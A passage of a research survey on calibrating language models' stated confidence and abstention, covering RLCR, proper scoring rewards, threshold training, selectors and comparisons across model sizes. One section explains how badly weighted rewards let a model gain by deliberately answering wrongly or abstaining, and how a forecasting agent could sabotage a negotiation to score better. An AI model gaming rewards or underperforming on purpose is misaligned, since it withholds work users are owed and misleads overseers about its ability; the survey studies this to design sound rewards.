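The best stated probability is therefore $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model could not always find the answer in the text. They trained the model on 20,000 examples. The table also shows results on six other datasets, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and everyday knowledge.

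| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about 1 point. The model's stated confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones only modestly, since its Brier score of 0.21 is only about 11% better than it would get by always stating its average accuracy.

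On the other datasets, RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, which is less than half that of the correctness-only model but still large. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's probabilities for conflicting answers often added up to more than 100%.

RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before stating a probability. Leaving out this analysis cut the average HotpotQA reply from 249 tokens to 113 and raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to write the same analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward.

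In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 and almost matched the accuracy of correctness-only training. Adding a short supervised stage first, using 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%.

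*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports better results with a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. Across five methods that reward calibration, adding this stage lowered average ECE and raised average accuracy by 1.2 points on familiar tasks and 1.5 points on unfamiliar ones. The supervised stage alone, however, reduced AUROC on unfamiliar tasks from 0.66 to 0.61, and the reinforcement learning that followed was needed to improve discrimination.

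### What calibration costs in accuracy

The theorem behind RLCR shows which behaviour earns the highest reward, but training may not find it. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on mathematics problems with both rewards:

| Model | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
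| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

RLCR improved calibration every time, but it lowered accuracy by anywhere from less than 1 point to more than 7. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* also reports that rewards combining accuracy and calibration noticeably reduce performance. However, Lee and Lee found that on unfamiliar tasks, two of the three models were more accurate after RLCR than after correctness-only training.

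One possible cause of the loss is that RLCR gives a model little extra reward for a right answer when its stated confidence is low. At a stated probability $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one. At 5%, the difference is only 0.1, compared with 1 under a correctness-only reward. This effect may not explain every case, because an algorithm that divides by the spread of rewards can remove it.

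Lee and Lee's own method asks the model for its confidence in the answer, $q$, and a second probability, $r$, that its reasoning is sound. The reward subtracts a penalty proportional to $(q-r)^2$ when the answer is right and to $r^2$ when it is wrong. Trained this way, the distilled Llama model reached 56.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.25, both better than with RLCR. But the reward is no longer proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. This can offset overconfidence in today's models, but it would make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

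### When a wrong answer earns more than an honest one

A proper score encourages a model to state its confidence honestly, but doesn't necessarily encourage it to give a good answer. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, $-(q-c)^2$, a model can write gibberish, state 0% confidence and earn the maximum reward of zero, the same as for a right answer at 100% confidence. An answer with an 80% chance of being right, stated with 80% confidence, earns −0.16 on average, so a model that is unsure can earn more by deliberately answering wrongly.

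Adding a correctness reward removes this incentive only if the two parts are in the right proportion. With an unscaled log score, the expected reward for honest confidence is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This is negative unless $p$ exceeds about 0.65. Below that, the model does better with a surely wrong answer at 0% confidence. The table compares the expected rewards for honest confidence:

| Chance of being right | RLCR | Correctness minus twice the Brier score | Correctness plus log score | Negative Brier score only |
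|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | −0.16 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that, under a proper reward, a model never gains by making its answer worse if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated probability. The log score violates this condition when the stated probability is near 0%, because a right answer then receives a huge penalty and a wrong one almost none.

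Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on four datasets. The table shows accuracy on their version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, at three levels of difficulty, and on the easiest group of problems from the mathematics collection DeepMath:

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
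| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Negative Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Without a correctness reward, accuracy collapsed on all four datasets. The two badly proportioned combinations reduced accuracy proportionally most on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Correctness plus log score reduced accuracy by about 90% on the hard HotpotQA questions and 68% on the easy ones. On another mathematics collection, BigMath, the same reward lowered accuracy by only 2 to 6 points, so the incentive does not always take full effect. A developer could easily miss a loss concentrated on hard questions if overall accuracy still rises during training.

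Some of the failed models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%. This is an honest abstention, but the models could often have answered those questions correctly. Subtracting twice the Brier score in effect rewards abstention whenever the chance of being right is below 50%.

If the log score is shrunk to about a fifth of its size, a model gains by being deliberately wrong only when its chance of being right is below about 1%. On all four datasets, accuracy with this smaller score stayed close to the level reached by rewarding correctness alone. But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee good training. A model trained with another reward that met it, which combined features of the Brier and log scores, reached only 33% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems.

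Forecasts of external events avoid this problem because the model cannot make its prediction wrong on purpose. If an event has an 80% chance, the term $p(1-p)$ in the expected Brier score is 0.16 whatever probability the model states, so the model can improve its expected score only by reporting its honest estimate. A proper score can therefore serve as the whole reward for yes-or-no forecasts.

This protection no longer holds if the model also chooses what to predict. Chandak and colleagues therefore had to reward correctness as well, because their forecaster generates its own answers. A similar problem arises when an agent can influence the event it forecasts. For example, an agent that is negotiating a deal and forecasting its outcome could improve its score by making the talks fail.

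### A small model against much larger ones

Wu and colleagues tested whether this kind of training can make a small model better than much larger ones at judging its own answers. Their best-known version trains Qwen3-4B on mathematics with the same reward as RLCR, obtained by averaging over all thresholds. Another version uses the critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward during some kinds of reinforcement learning. When the reward is for correctness, the critic's output can be used to estimate the chance that an answer is right.

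The main test was BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The larger models, from 2025, received only a prompt asking for their confidence. The last column gives the skill score relative to always stating the model's own average accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.60 | −190% |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness-only reward | 36% | 0.79 | 0.52 | −125% |
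| Qwen3-4B, reward over all thresholds | 40% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence from the critic | 39% | 0.88 | 0.14 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 0.70 | 0.39 | −56% |

The trained 4B model was far better than GPT-5 at identifying its own errors, although it solved many fewer problems. Recalibration could not close the gap in identifying errors. But the comparison somewhat favours the weaker model, because many of the problems may be so far beyond it that its failures are easy to spot, while GPT-5's errors may be subtler. Even before training, the 4B model had a slightly higher AUROC than GPT-5.

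The advantage mostly disappeared on SimpleQA, whose factual questions are unlike the training problems. The 4B model's AUROC was 0.70, ahead of Grok-4's 0.66 but behind GPT-5's 0.84. It answered 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its Brier score of 0.34 was more than six times worse than if it had always stated 5.8% confidence. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration error of 0.46 as comparable to those of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.45) and Grok-4 (0.31).

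The critic transferred less well. It was the best calibrated of all the models on BeyondAIME, with a calibration error of 0.06, but its error on SimpleQA was 0.67.

Wu and colleagues also trained the model to state a probability for each step of a solution, using only the correctness of the final answer as feedback. The product of these probabilities was a good estimate of whether the whole solution was correct, but the probabilities for individual steps were too high. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, so a model can indicate that a solution is probably wrong without identifying which step is likely to be at fault.

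Using the lowest probability as the overall confidence works better for this purpose, because the model has to assign 11% to a particular step to reach the same result. With this method, the AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

A model can also be trained to abstain, rather than to state a probability and leave someone else to decide whether to answer. The simplest reward is the threshold score with one fixed penalty for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that TruthRL uses a penalty of 1, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty.

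Wu and colleagues first tried to train a single model to handle every threshold by stating a random threshold $t$ in each prompt and using the matching penalty. The model's rates of abstention and error hardly changed with the threshold, and it abstained too often even at $t = 0$.

He et al. attribute much of this failure to GRPO's division by the spread of rewards, the same step that makes event forecasts overconfident. When a group of replies earns only two different rewards, this division removes the size of the difference between them, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

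A simplified example shows how this affects abstention. Suppose a model abstains in half of its samples and gives the same answer in the other half. At $t = 0.9$, the advantages without the division are:

| The answer is | Reward for answering | Advantage of answering | Advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | −9 | −4.5 | +4.5 |

Over many questions of this kind, the push towards answering equals the push towards abstaining when 90% of the answers are right, since 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.1 × 4.5. Dividing by the spread turns every advantage into +1 or −1, so the two pushes are equal when 50% of the answers are right, regardless of the threshold in the prompt.

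Without the division, a few errors at high thresholds can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. He and colleagues multiply all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$, which does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They raise $b$ from 0 to 1 during training, so that large penalties early on help the model learn the difference between thresholds and smaller ones later keep training stable. Abstention rates fluctuated sharply when $b$ was fixed at 0, and the model did not learn to distinguish the thresholds when $b$ was fixed at 1.

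He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models in this way on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the 4B model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% across eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but its accuracy was still about 9 points below the 90% target.

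They also compared their method with applying an external threshold $t$ to the probabilities that RLCR models state. The score below gives $1-t$ for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t$ for an error, averaged over ten thresholds and all eight benchmarks. The shortfall is the average amount by which accuracy on answered questions fell below the threshold.

| Model and method | Accuracy when always answering | Shortfall | Score |
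|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, correctness-only reward | 47.1% | 0.151 | 0.072 |
| 4B, RLCR with external threshold | 46.4% | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| 4B, threshold in the prompt | 46.6% | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| 30B, correctness-only reward | 52.3% | 0.130 | 0.088 |
| 30B, RLCR with external threshold | 52.1% | 0.092 | 0.146 |
| 30B, threshold in the prompt | 52.4% | 0.083 | 0.188 |

RLCR scored higher at 4B, and training with thresholds in the prompt scored higher at 30B. Training with thresholds gives finer control. The 30B RLCR model stated confidence only in multiples of 10%, while the model trained by He and colleagues responded to changes in the threshold as small as 1 percentage point.

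On factual questions that the models could rarely answer, both methods did worse than always abstaining, which would have scored zero. On a revised version of SimpleQA, where the 4B models were right less than 6% of the time, training with thresholds scored −0.107 and RLCR scored −0.094.

### Why abstention is hard to learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question, so it can teach a model when to abstain only if some attempts abstain and others don't. Terven and colleagues show that if every attempt is an answer, the model still learns to prefer right answers to wrong ones but learns nothing about whether it should have abstained. Their scale gives $1-t$ for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-t$ for a wrong answer. Raising the threshold $t$ therefore lowers every answer's reward by the same amount, and subtracting the group's mean reward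 removes this change.

If the model abstains on every attempt, all the rewards are zero and it learns nothing. This can stop it from improving on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 5% of the time. With a correctness-only reward, training would reinforce the rare successes and might gradually make them more common. A model that has learned to abstain on these problems no longer produces successes to reinforce. Terven and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jha and colleagues that ran into limited exploration on open-ended tasks.

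He and colleagues set the threshold to zero in at least 10% of their training examples, so the model had to keep answering all kinds of questions. This may help explain why their models stayed almost as accurate as those trained only for correctness. Groups with identical rewards still became the majority during training.

### Training a separate selector

Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with a simpler alternative that leaves the answering model unchanged. They used Qwen3-14B to answer TriviaQA questions. They then trained a separate set of parameters, the selector, on 8,000 labelled examples to predict whether each answer was correct. After they recalibrated the selector's predictions, a program released an answer only if its predicted probability of being correct exceeded a threshold.

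They also trained the model itself to answer or abstain, using four variants of reinforcement learning with three runs each. The tests used thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, both absent from that training. None of the methods was trained on NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: score | Answered | Wrong among answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold in prompt | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 |
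| Best reinforcement learning variant | 0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 |
| Untrained model's confidence, recalibrated | 0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 |
| Selector | 0.042 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than the untrained model did using its recalibrated confidence, and a smaller share of its answers were wrong. It led by 0.018 (99% interval 0.010 to 0.026). Refitting the untrained model's confidence on the same 8,000 labels didn't improve results. The selector did better because it was better at separating correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for the untrained model.

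Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious than the prompt alone did. But the results varied so much between runs that Terven and colleagues could not tell which design choices helped. For instance, making the penalty depend on the threshold in the prompt raised the average score by 0.036, with a 99% interval from −0.022 to 0.084.

When the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the best variant answered only 2 percentage points fewer questions. A variant trained with a fixed penalty showed almost the same change. Terven and colleagues had removed the division by the spread of rewards, so that step alone is not enough to make a model respond to the threshold. Their reward scale corresponds to $b = 1$, the setting at which He and colleagues' model also failed to distinguish thresholds. Terven and colleagues' training was also much shorter, with 504 questions per run.

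The comparison does not show that selectors are better in general, because the selector trained on all 2,000 questions, about four times as many as each reinforcement learning run. The selector did need less computing time. Its three runs took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs.

Automatic grading also affected the absolute scores. In a check of 150 responses, exact matching had marked 40 correct ones as wrong. Correcting these errors left the selector's advantage on TriviaQA almost unchanged and raised its NQ-Open score from −0.012 to −0.004, still no better than always abstaining.

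The selector ranked answers to NQ-Open questions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but it was recalibrated on TriviaQA. At a threshold of 0.85, it released answers to 4.3% of the NQ-Open questions. About a third of those answers were wrong when scored by exact match, more than twice the 15% error rate at which answering breaks even.

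## How calibration differs between small and large models

A larger model can be better calibrated because its confidence more accurately reflects how likely each answer is to be right, or because it is right more often. Only the first improvement helps identify wrong answers.

### Eleven models from 0.5B to 14B

In August 2026, Jianru Shen tested eleven open models in the same way for *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Five were Qwen2.5 models, three were Llama and three were Gemma 3. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with the letter of an option and stated its confidence as a whole number. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which contains grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options repeat common misconceptions. Shen used 200 questions from each collection for recalibration and tested on the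 remaining 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA.

The correct option always came first in the TruthfulQA data, so a program that always answered "A" would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, that program scored 24.8%.

The Qwen2.5 models cover the widest range of sizes:

| Qwen2.5 | ARC: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
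| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 22.4% | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.21 | 0.49 | 42.9% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.23 | 0.55 | 59.0% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.04 | 0.58 | 69.2% | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.02 | 0.66 | 78.5% | 0.13 | 0.63 |

The ECE falls steeply with size, but the larger models do not state lower confidence. The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both collections. An overconfident model's average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. On ARC, this is about 83% for the 0.5B model and 94% for the 14B model. Between these two sizes, accuracy rose by 58 percentage points and average confidence by only about 11.

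Calibration that comes from high accuracy disappears when the questions get harder. The 7B model needed almost no temperature correction on ARC, where the best temperature was 0.97, but needed a large one on TruthfulQA, where it was 8.94.

Larger Qwen models also distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones better, but AUROC rose only from chance level to about 0.65. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the ARC questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.51, so a model can answer most questions correctly and still be unable to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

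### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Shen proves that a strictly increasing recalibration function $g$ leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. The answers with a recalibrated confidence of at least $g(c)$ are exactly those with a raw confidence of at least $c$, so every cutoff on one scale has a matching cutoff on the other that selects the same answers and therefore the same errors. The AUROC is also unchanged.

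Another of Shen's proofs concerns recalibration with a temperature alone. If a model's confidence is always above one half, its log-odds are always positive, and dividing them by a positive temperature keeps them positive. The recalibrated confidence $\hat c$ therefore also stays above one half. The ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so for a model with an accuracy below one half,

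$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \overline{\hat c} - \text{acc} \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \text{acc}$$

No temperature can bring the error below this floor.

Temperature scaling alone did not fix Gemma3-1B's overconfidence on ARC. The model was right 25.5% of the time, and its raw ECE of 0.687 implies an average confidence of about 94%, or log-odds of 2.8. A temperature of 100, the highest that Shen tried, shrinks the log-odds to 0.028, which is a confidence of 50.7% and still about 25 points too high. Temperature scaling can't bring positive log-odds below zero, so confidence stays above 50% and the ECE can't fall below 0.5 − 0.255 = 0.245. The measured ECE was 0.262. Subtracting a bias of 1.1 as well gives log-odds of −1.07, which is a confidence of 25.5%, equal to the model's accuracy. With a fitted slope and bias, the measured ECE fell to 0.030.

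Shen reports that eight of the 22 combinations of model and question collection came within one percentage point of the floor. In the paper's table, five did, and the other three were 1.5 to 3 points above it. Answers with a stated confidence of 100% may explain the difference. A confidence of 100% has infinite log-odds, so a program has to replace it with a value such as 99.9999%, which a temperature of 100 turns into 53%.

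After recalibration, Gemma3-1B had an ECE of 0.030, which would be excellent for any model, but its AUROC remained 0.516 because recalibration could not change it. Better confidence estimates might not have helped much either, since the model's accuracy of 25.5% is about what random guessing would achieve. If it was mostly guessing, luck determined which answers were right, and nothing inside the model could have predicted them. Its recalibrated confidence is about 25% for nearly every answer, so users can tell that the model is unreliable but not which of its answers are likely to be right.

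### Which models earned a certified error limit

A company that lets a model answer without supervision may want a guarantee that the model's error rate stays within a set limit. Shen tests each possible confidence cutoff on the 200 recalibration questions and calculates the highest true error rate consistent with the observed errors at 95% confidence. The calculation corrects for the higher chance of a lucky result when many cutoffs are tried. The model receives a certificate if the calculated rate is within the limit for at least one cutoff.

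With a limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations passed:

| Model | Questions | Answered | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

None passed with a limit of 10%, partly because there were few recalibration questions. With about 20 cutoffs to choose from, a model that answers all 200 questions can make at most 24 errors (12%) and still pass under the 20% limit, or 8 errors (4%) under the 10% limit. Failing the test therefore doesn't show that a model is unsafe. Gemma3-12B got no certificate for ARC, although it was wrong on only 10.8% of the test questions.

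The two models certified on ARC were accurate enough to qualify while answering almost every question. Only Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA qualified by withholding a large share of its answers.

The certificates also don't hold for other kinds of question. When Shen applied cutoffs chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating for each collection reduced Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but Llama3.1-8B's stayed at about 30.

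### Whether larger models are better at spotting their own errors

Stated confidence may understate what small models know about their own answers. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, asked five models whether their own answers were correct and used token probabilities as the measure of confidence. The models ranged from Ministral-3-3B to GPT-4.1, a large model from 2025. With the simplest of their methods, the results for these two were:

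| Questions | GPT-4.1: accuracy | AUROC | Ministral-3-3B: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 65% | 0.71 | 36% | 0.57 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 56% | 0.62 | 35% | 0.67 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 42% | 0.64 | 20% | 0.65 |

GPT-4.1 was much more accurate on all three collections but had the higher AUROC on only one. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a small model's confidence can be as reliable as a large one's. This conclusion is a little too strong, because each model's AUROC depends on its own mistakes, and GPT-4.1's may have been harder to detect.

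A model's training can matter as much as its size. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) also measured confidence by the token probability of "True". On ARC, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC to 0.89, from 0.56 with a measure based on the probability of the answer text. For a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, the "True" measure did worse than the answer-text measure on both ARC and TruthfulQA. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.36 on TruthfulQA, which means it usually gave its wrong answers more confidence than its right ones.

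The 0.89 is not directly comparable with the 0.58 that Shen measured for the same Qwen model's stated confidence on ARC. Phalod chose the answers by comparing the average token probability of each option. The published error curve suggests that more than a third of these answers were wrong, compared with 12% in Shen's test, and many of those errors were probably easy for the model to detect.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that earlier research repeatedly found larger models to be better calibrated. Its own tests of how well confidence holds up under variations in language showed only a mild improvement with model size, often inconsistent across models and methods.

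### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Fine-tuning can improve a model's confidence estimates, but it's not obvious what the model has learned. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined this with ten open models, most of them between 3B and 9B parameters. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability it would give to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories absent from the training set.

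The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. The comparison is slightly uneven because the trained models gave their prediction through an added output instead of writing a number.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, the consistency of the model's answers. If the model gives the $M$ options the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, its consistency is

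$$1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln M}$$

Consistency is 0 when the model is equally likely to pick any option and 1 when it always picks the same one. A model that gives 97% probability to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three has an accuracy of 1% on that question but a consistency of 0.88.

The trained Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy (0.99) on arithmetic, where the test category closely resembled the training categories. On medical questions about new topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It was far too confident on questions where it consistently chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

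Distance from the training data largely explains this difference. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions but tracked consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence steadily tracked accuracy less and consistency more as the questions became less similar to those in training.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how accurate it is on familiar topics much as an outside observer would, by seeing the results. On unfamiliar topics it can rely only on its own beliefs, and it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. The consistency of a model's answers is a better guide to their accuracy when the model is more capable, because its firm answers are usually right. If so, small and large models with the same training should be similarly calibrated on familiar topics and differ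 more on unfamiliar ones.

For events with uncertain outcomes, consistency is a poor guide at any size, as with the coin tosses that GPT-4.1 always called "heads".

### What a fair comparison of sizes needs

To compare a small and a large model fairly, researchers should tune both on the same data, since otherwise the test measures the benefit of tuning along with any effect of size. They should also recalibrate both on the same labelled examples. A few hundred examples can remove most of a model's miscalibration, so a large model should not lose the comparison over an easily corrected error. The test should include new subject matter, because a tuned model may only have learned how often it succeeds on familiar topics. Researchers should report discrimination as well as calibration, because a model like the recalibrated Gemma3-1B will appear excellent if judged on calibration alone.

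The best-known results in favour of small models meet only part of this standard:

| Small model and its rival | Rival tuned too? | Both recalibrated? | New subject matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B against 70B, conversations | No | Yes | Yes |
| 14B against o1, Polymarket | No | No | Later events |
| 32B against 235B, news and Metaculus | No | No | Later events |
| 4B against GPT-5, mathematics | No | No | Yes, on SimpleQA |

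In the conversation study, the tuned 7B model kept a small lead over the 70B model on new datasets after both were recalibrated, but the 1B model gained almost nothing on those datasets. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the 4B model lost its advantage in spotting its own errors when it moved from mathematics to factual questions.

In all four cases, the larger model had no comparable tuning. The results support the claim that a tuned small model can match an untuned large one, which is useful to anyone who can tune only a small model. They don't show that size stops mattering once both models have the same training.

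### Studies that train several sizes alike

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B and a 30B model on the same 30,000 mathematics problems. Each model outputs one probability before reasoning and another after answering. The reward compares the first probability with the model's success rate across its attempts at that problem, and the second with whether that particular answer is right. The table shows results for the second probability. The skill scores, calculated from the published accuracies and Brier scores, compare each model with a baseline that always gives the model's own average accuracy as the probability.

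| Test | 7B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Skill | 30B: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 24% | 82% | 0.02 | 0.80 | 23% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38% | 0.09 | 0.59 | −4% | 58% | 0.03 | 0.73 | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.08 | 0.81 | 26% | 57% | 0.11 | 0.86 | 31% |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.30 | 0.67 | −243% | 5% | 0.40 | 0.67 | −359% |

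The 7B and 30B models were practically equal on familiar mathematics. On new subjects, the 30B model separated right from wrong answers better on GPQA and TriviaQA, as the findings of Yax and colleagues would suggest. It was not consistently better calibrated, however, since the 7B model had the lower ECE on both trivia collections. Both models were badly overconfident on SimpleQA, where they answered very few questions correctly.

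In the *CALIBER* study, calibration error on mathematics fell less for the 30B model than for the 7B model because it started lower. The 30B model's ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.02, while the 7B model's fell from 0.21 to 0.03. Only the 7B model needed the more elaborate method to reach this level. With the simpler RLCR reward, the 30B model still reached 0.03, but the 7B model only reached 0.09. The supervised fine-tuning by Yaldiz and colleagues also helped the smaller model more. On everyday knowledge, their 1.7B model improved about twice as much as their 8B model and ended at almost the same level.

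The comparison between the 7B and 30B models does not isolate the effect of size, because the models also have different architectures, and Finlay and colleagues trained the 7B model on the first probability alone for 400 of the 500 training steps but the 30B model for only 100. Before the calibration training, the 30B model was also no better at the mathematics problems than the 7B model.

In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 32B parameters, along with an 8B Llama model, on 16,000 mathematics problems. Calibration error fell substantially for all of them, but the 1.5B model became less confident as training went on and eventually stated a confidence of 0 for most answers. The researchers therefore used its checkpoint from step 30 of 150.

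The reward probably contributed to this collapse because it penalised the absolute difference between the model's stated confidence and the share of its eight attempts that were correct. A model that cannot distinguish easier problems from harder ones minimises this penalty by always stating the median share, which may well be zero for a weak model on hard problems. With a squared difference, the best constant answer would have been the mean share.

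Zhang and colleagues also built a system in which a small model passes a question to the 32B model when its confidence is below a cutoff. On problems like those in training, the system was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the 32B model alone when it used the 7B model, and 13.2 points less accurate when it used the early version of the 1.5B model. The 7B model kept 40% of the questions and the 1.5B model kept 37%. On the questions it kept, the 7B model was therefore about 4 points less accurate than the 32B model would have been, and the 1.5B model about 36 points less accurate. The 1.5B model was still overconfident on problems beyond its ability.

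The most systematic comparison of sizes measures decisions instead of probabilities. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained four Qwen3 models to decide, before attempting a question, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. They sampled five answers to each question to find out whether the model could solve it, and rewarded decisions that matched. After training they sampled again, in case the model's abilities had changed. The scores below are macro F1, which gives equal weight to the questions a model can solve and those it cannot:

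| Qwen3 | Mathematics: before | After | Gain | Science: before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 8B | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

The gain was smallest at 14B in both subjects, possibly because stronger models have fewer failures to learn from. The smallest model ended with a better score than the largest. In mathematics, a question counted as solvable if at least one of five answers was correct. The trend may not hold for other model families, since the gain in mathematics for OLMo 2 models rose from 0.15 at 7B to 0.22 at 13B.

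The training method mattered more than size here. Supervised fine-tuning on the bare decisions left the 14B model with 7% of its original performance on science questions, whereas reinforcement learning preserved all of it.

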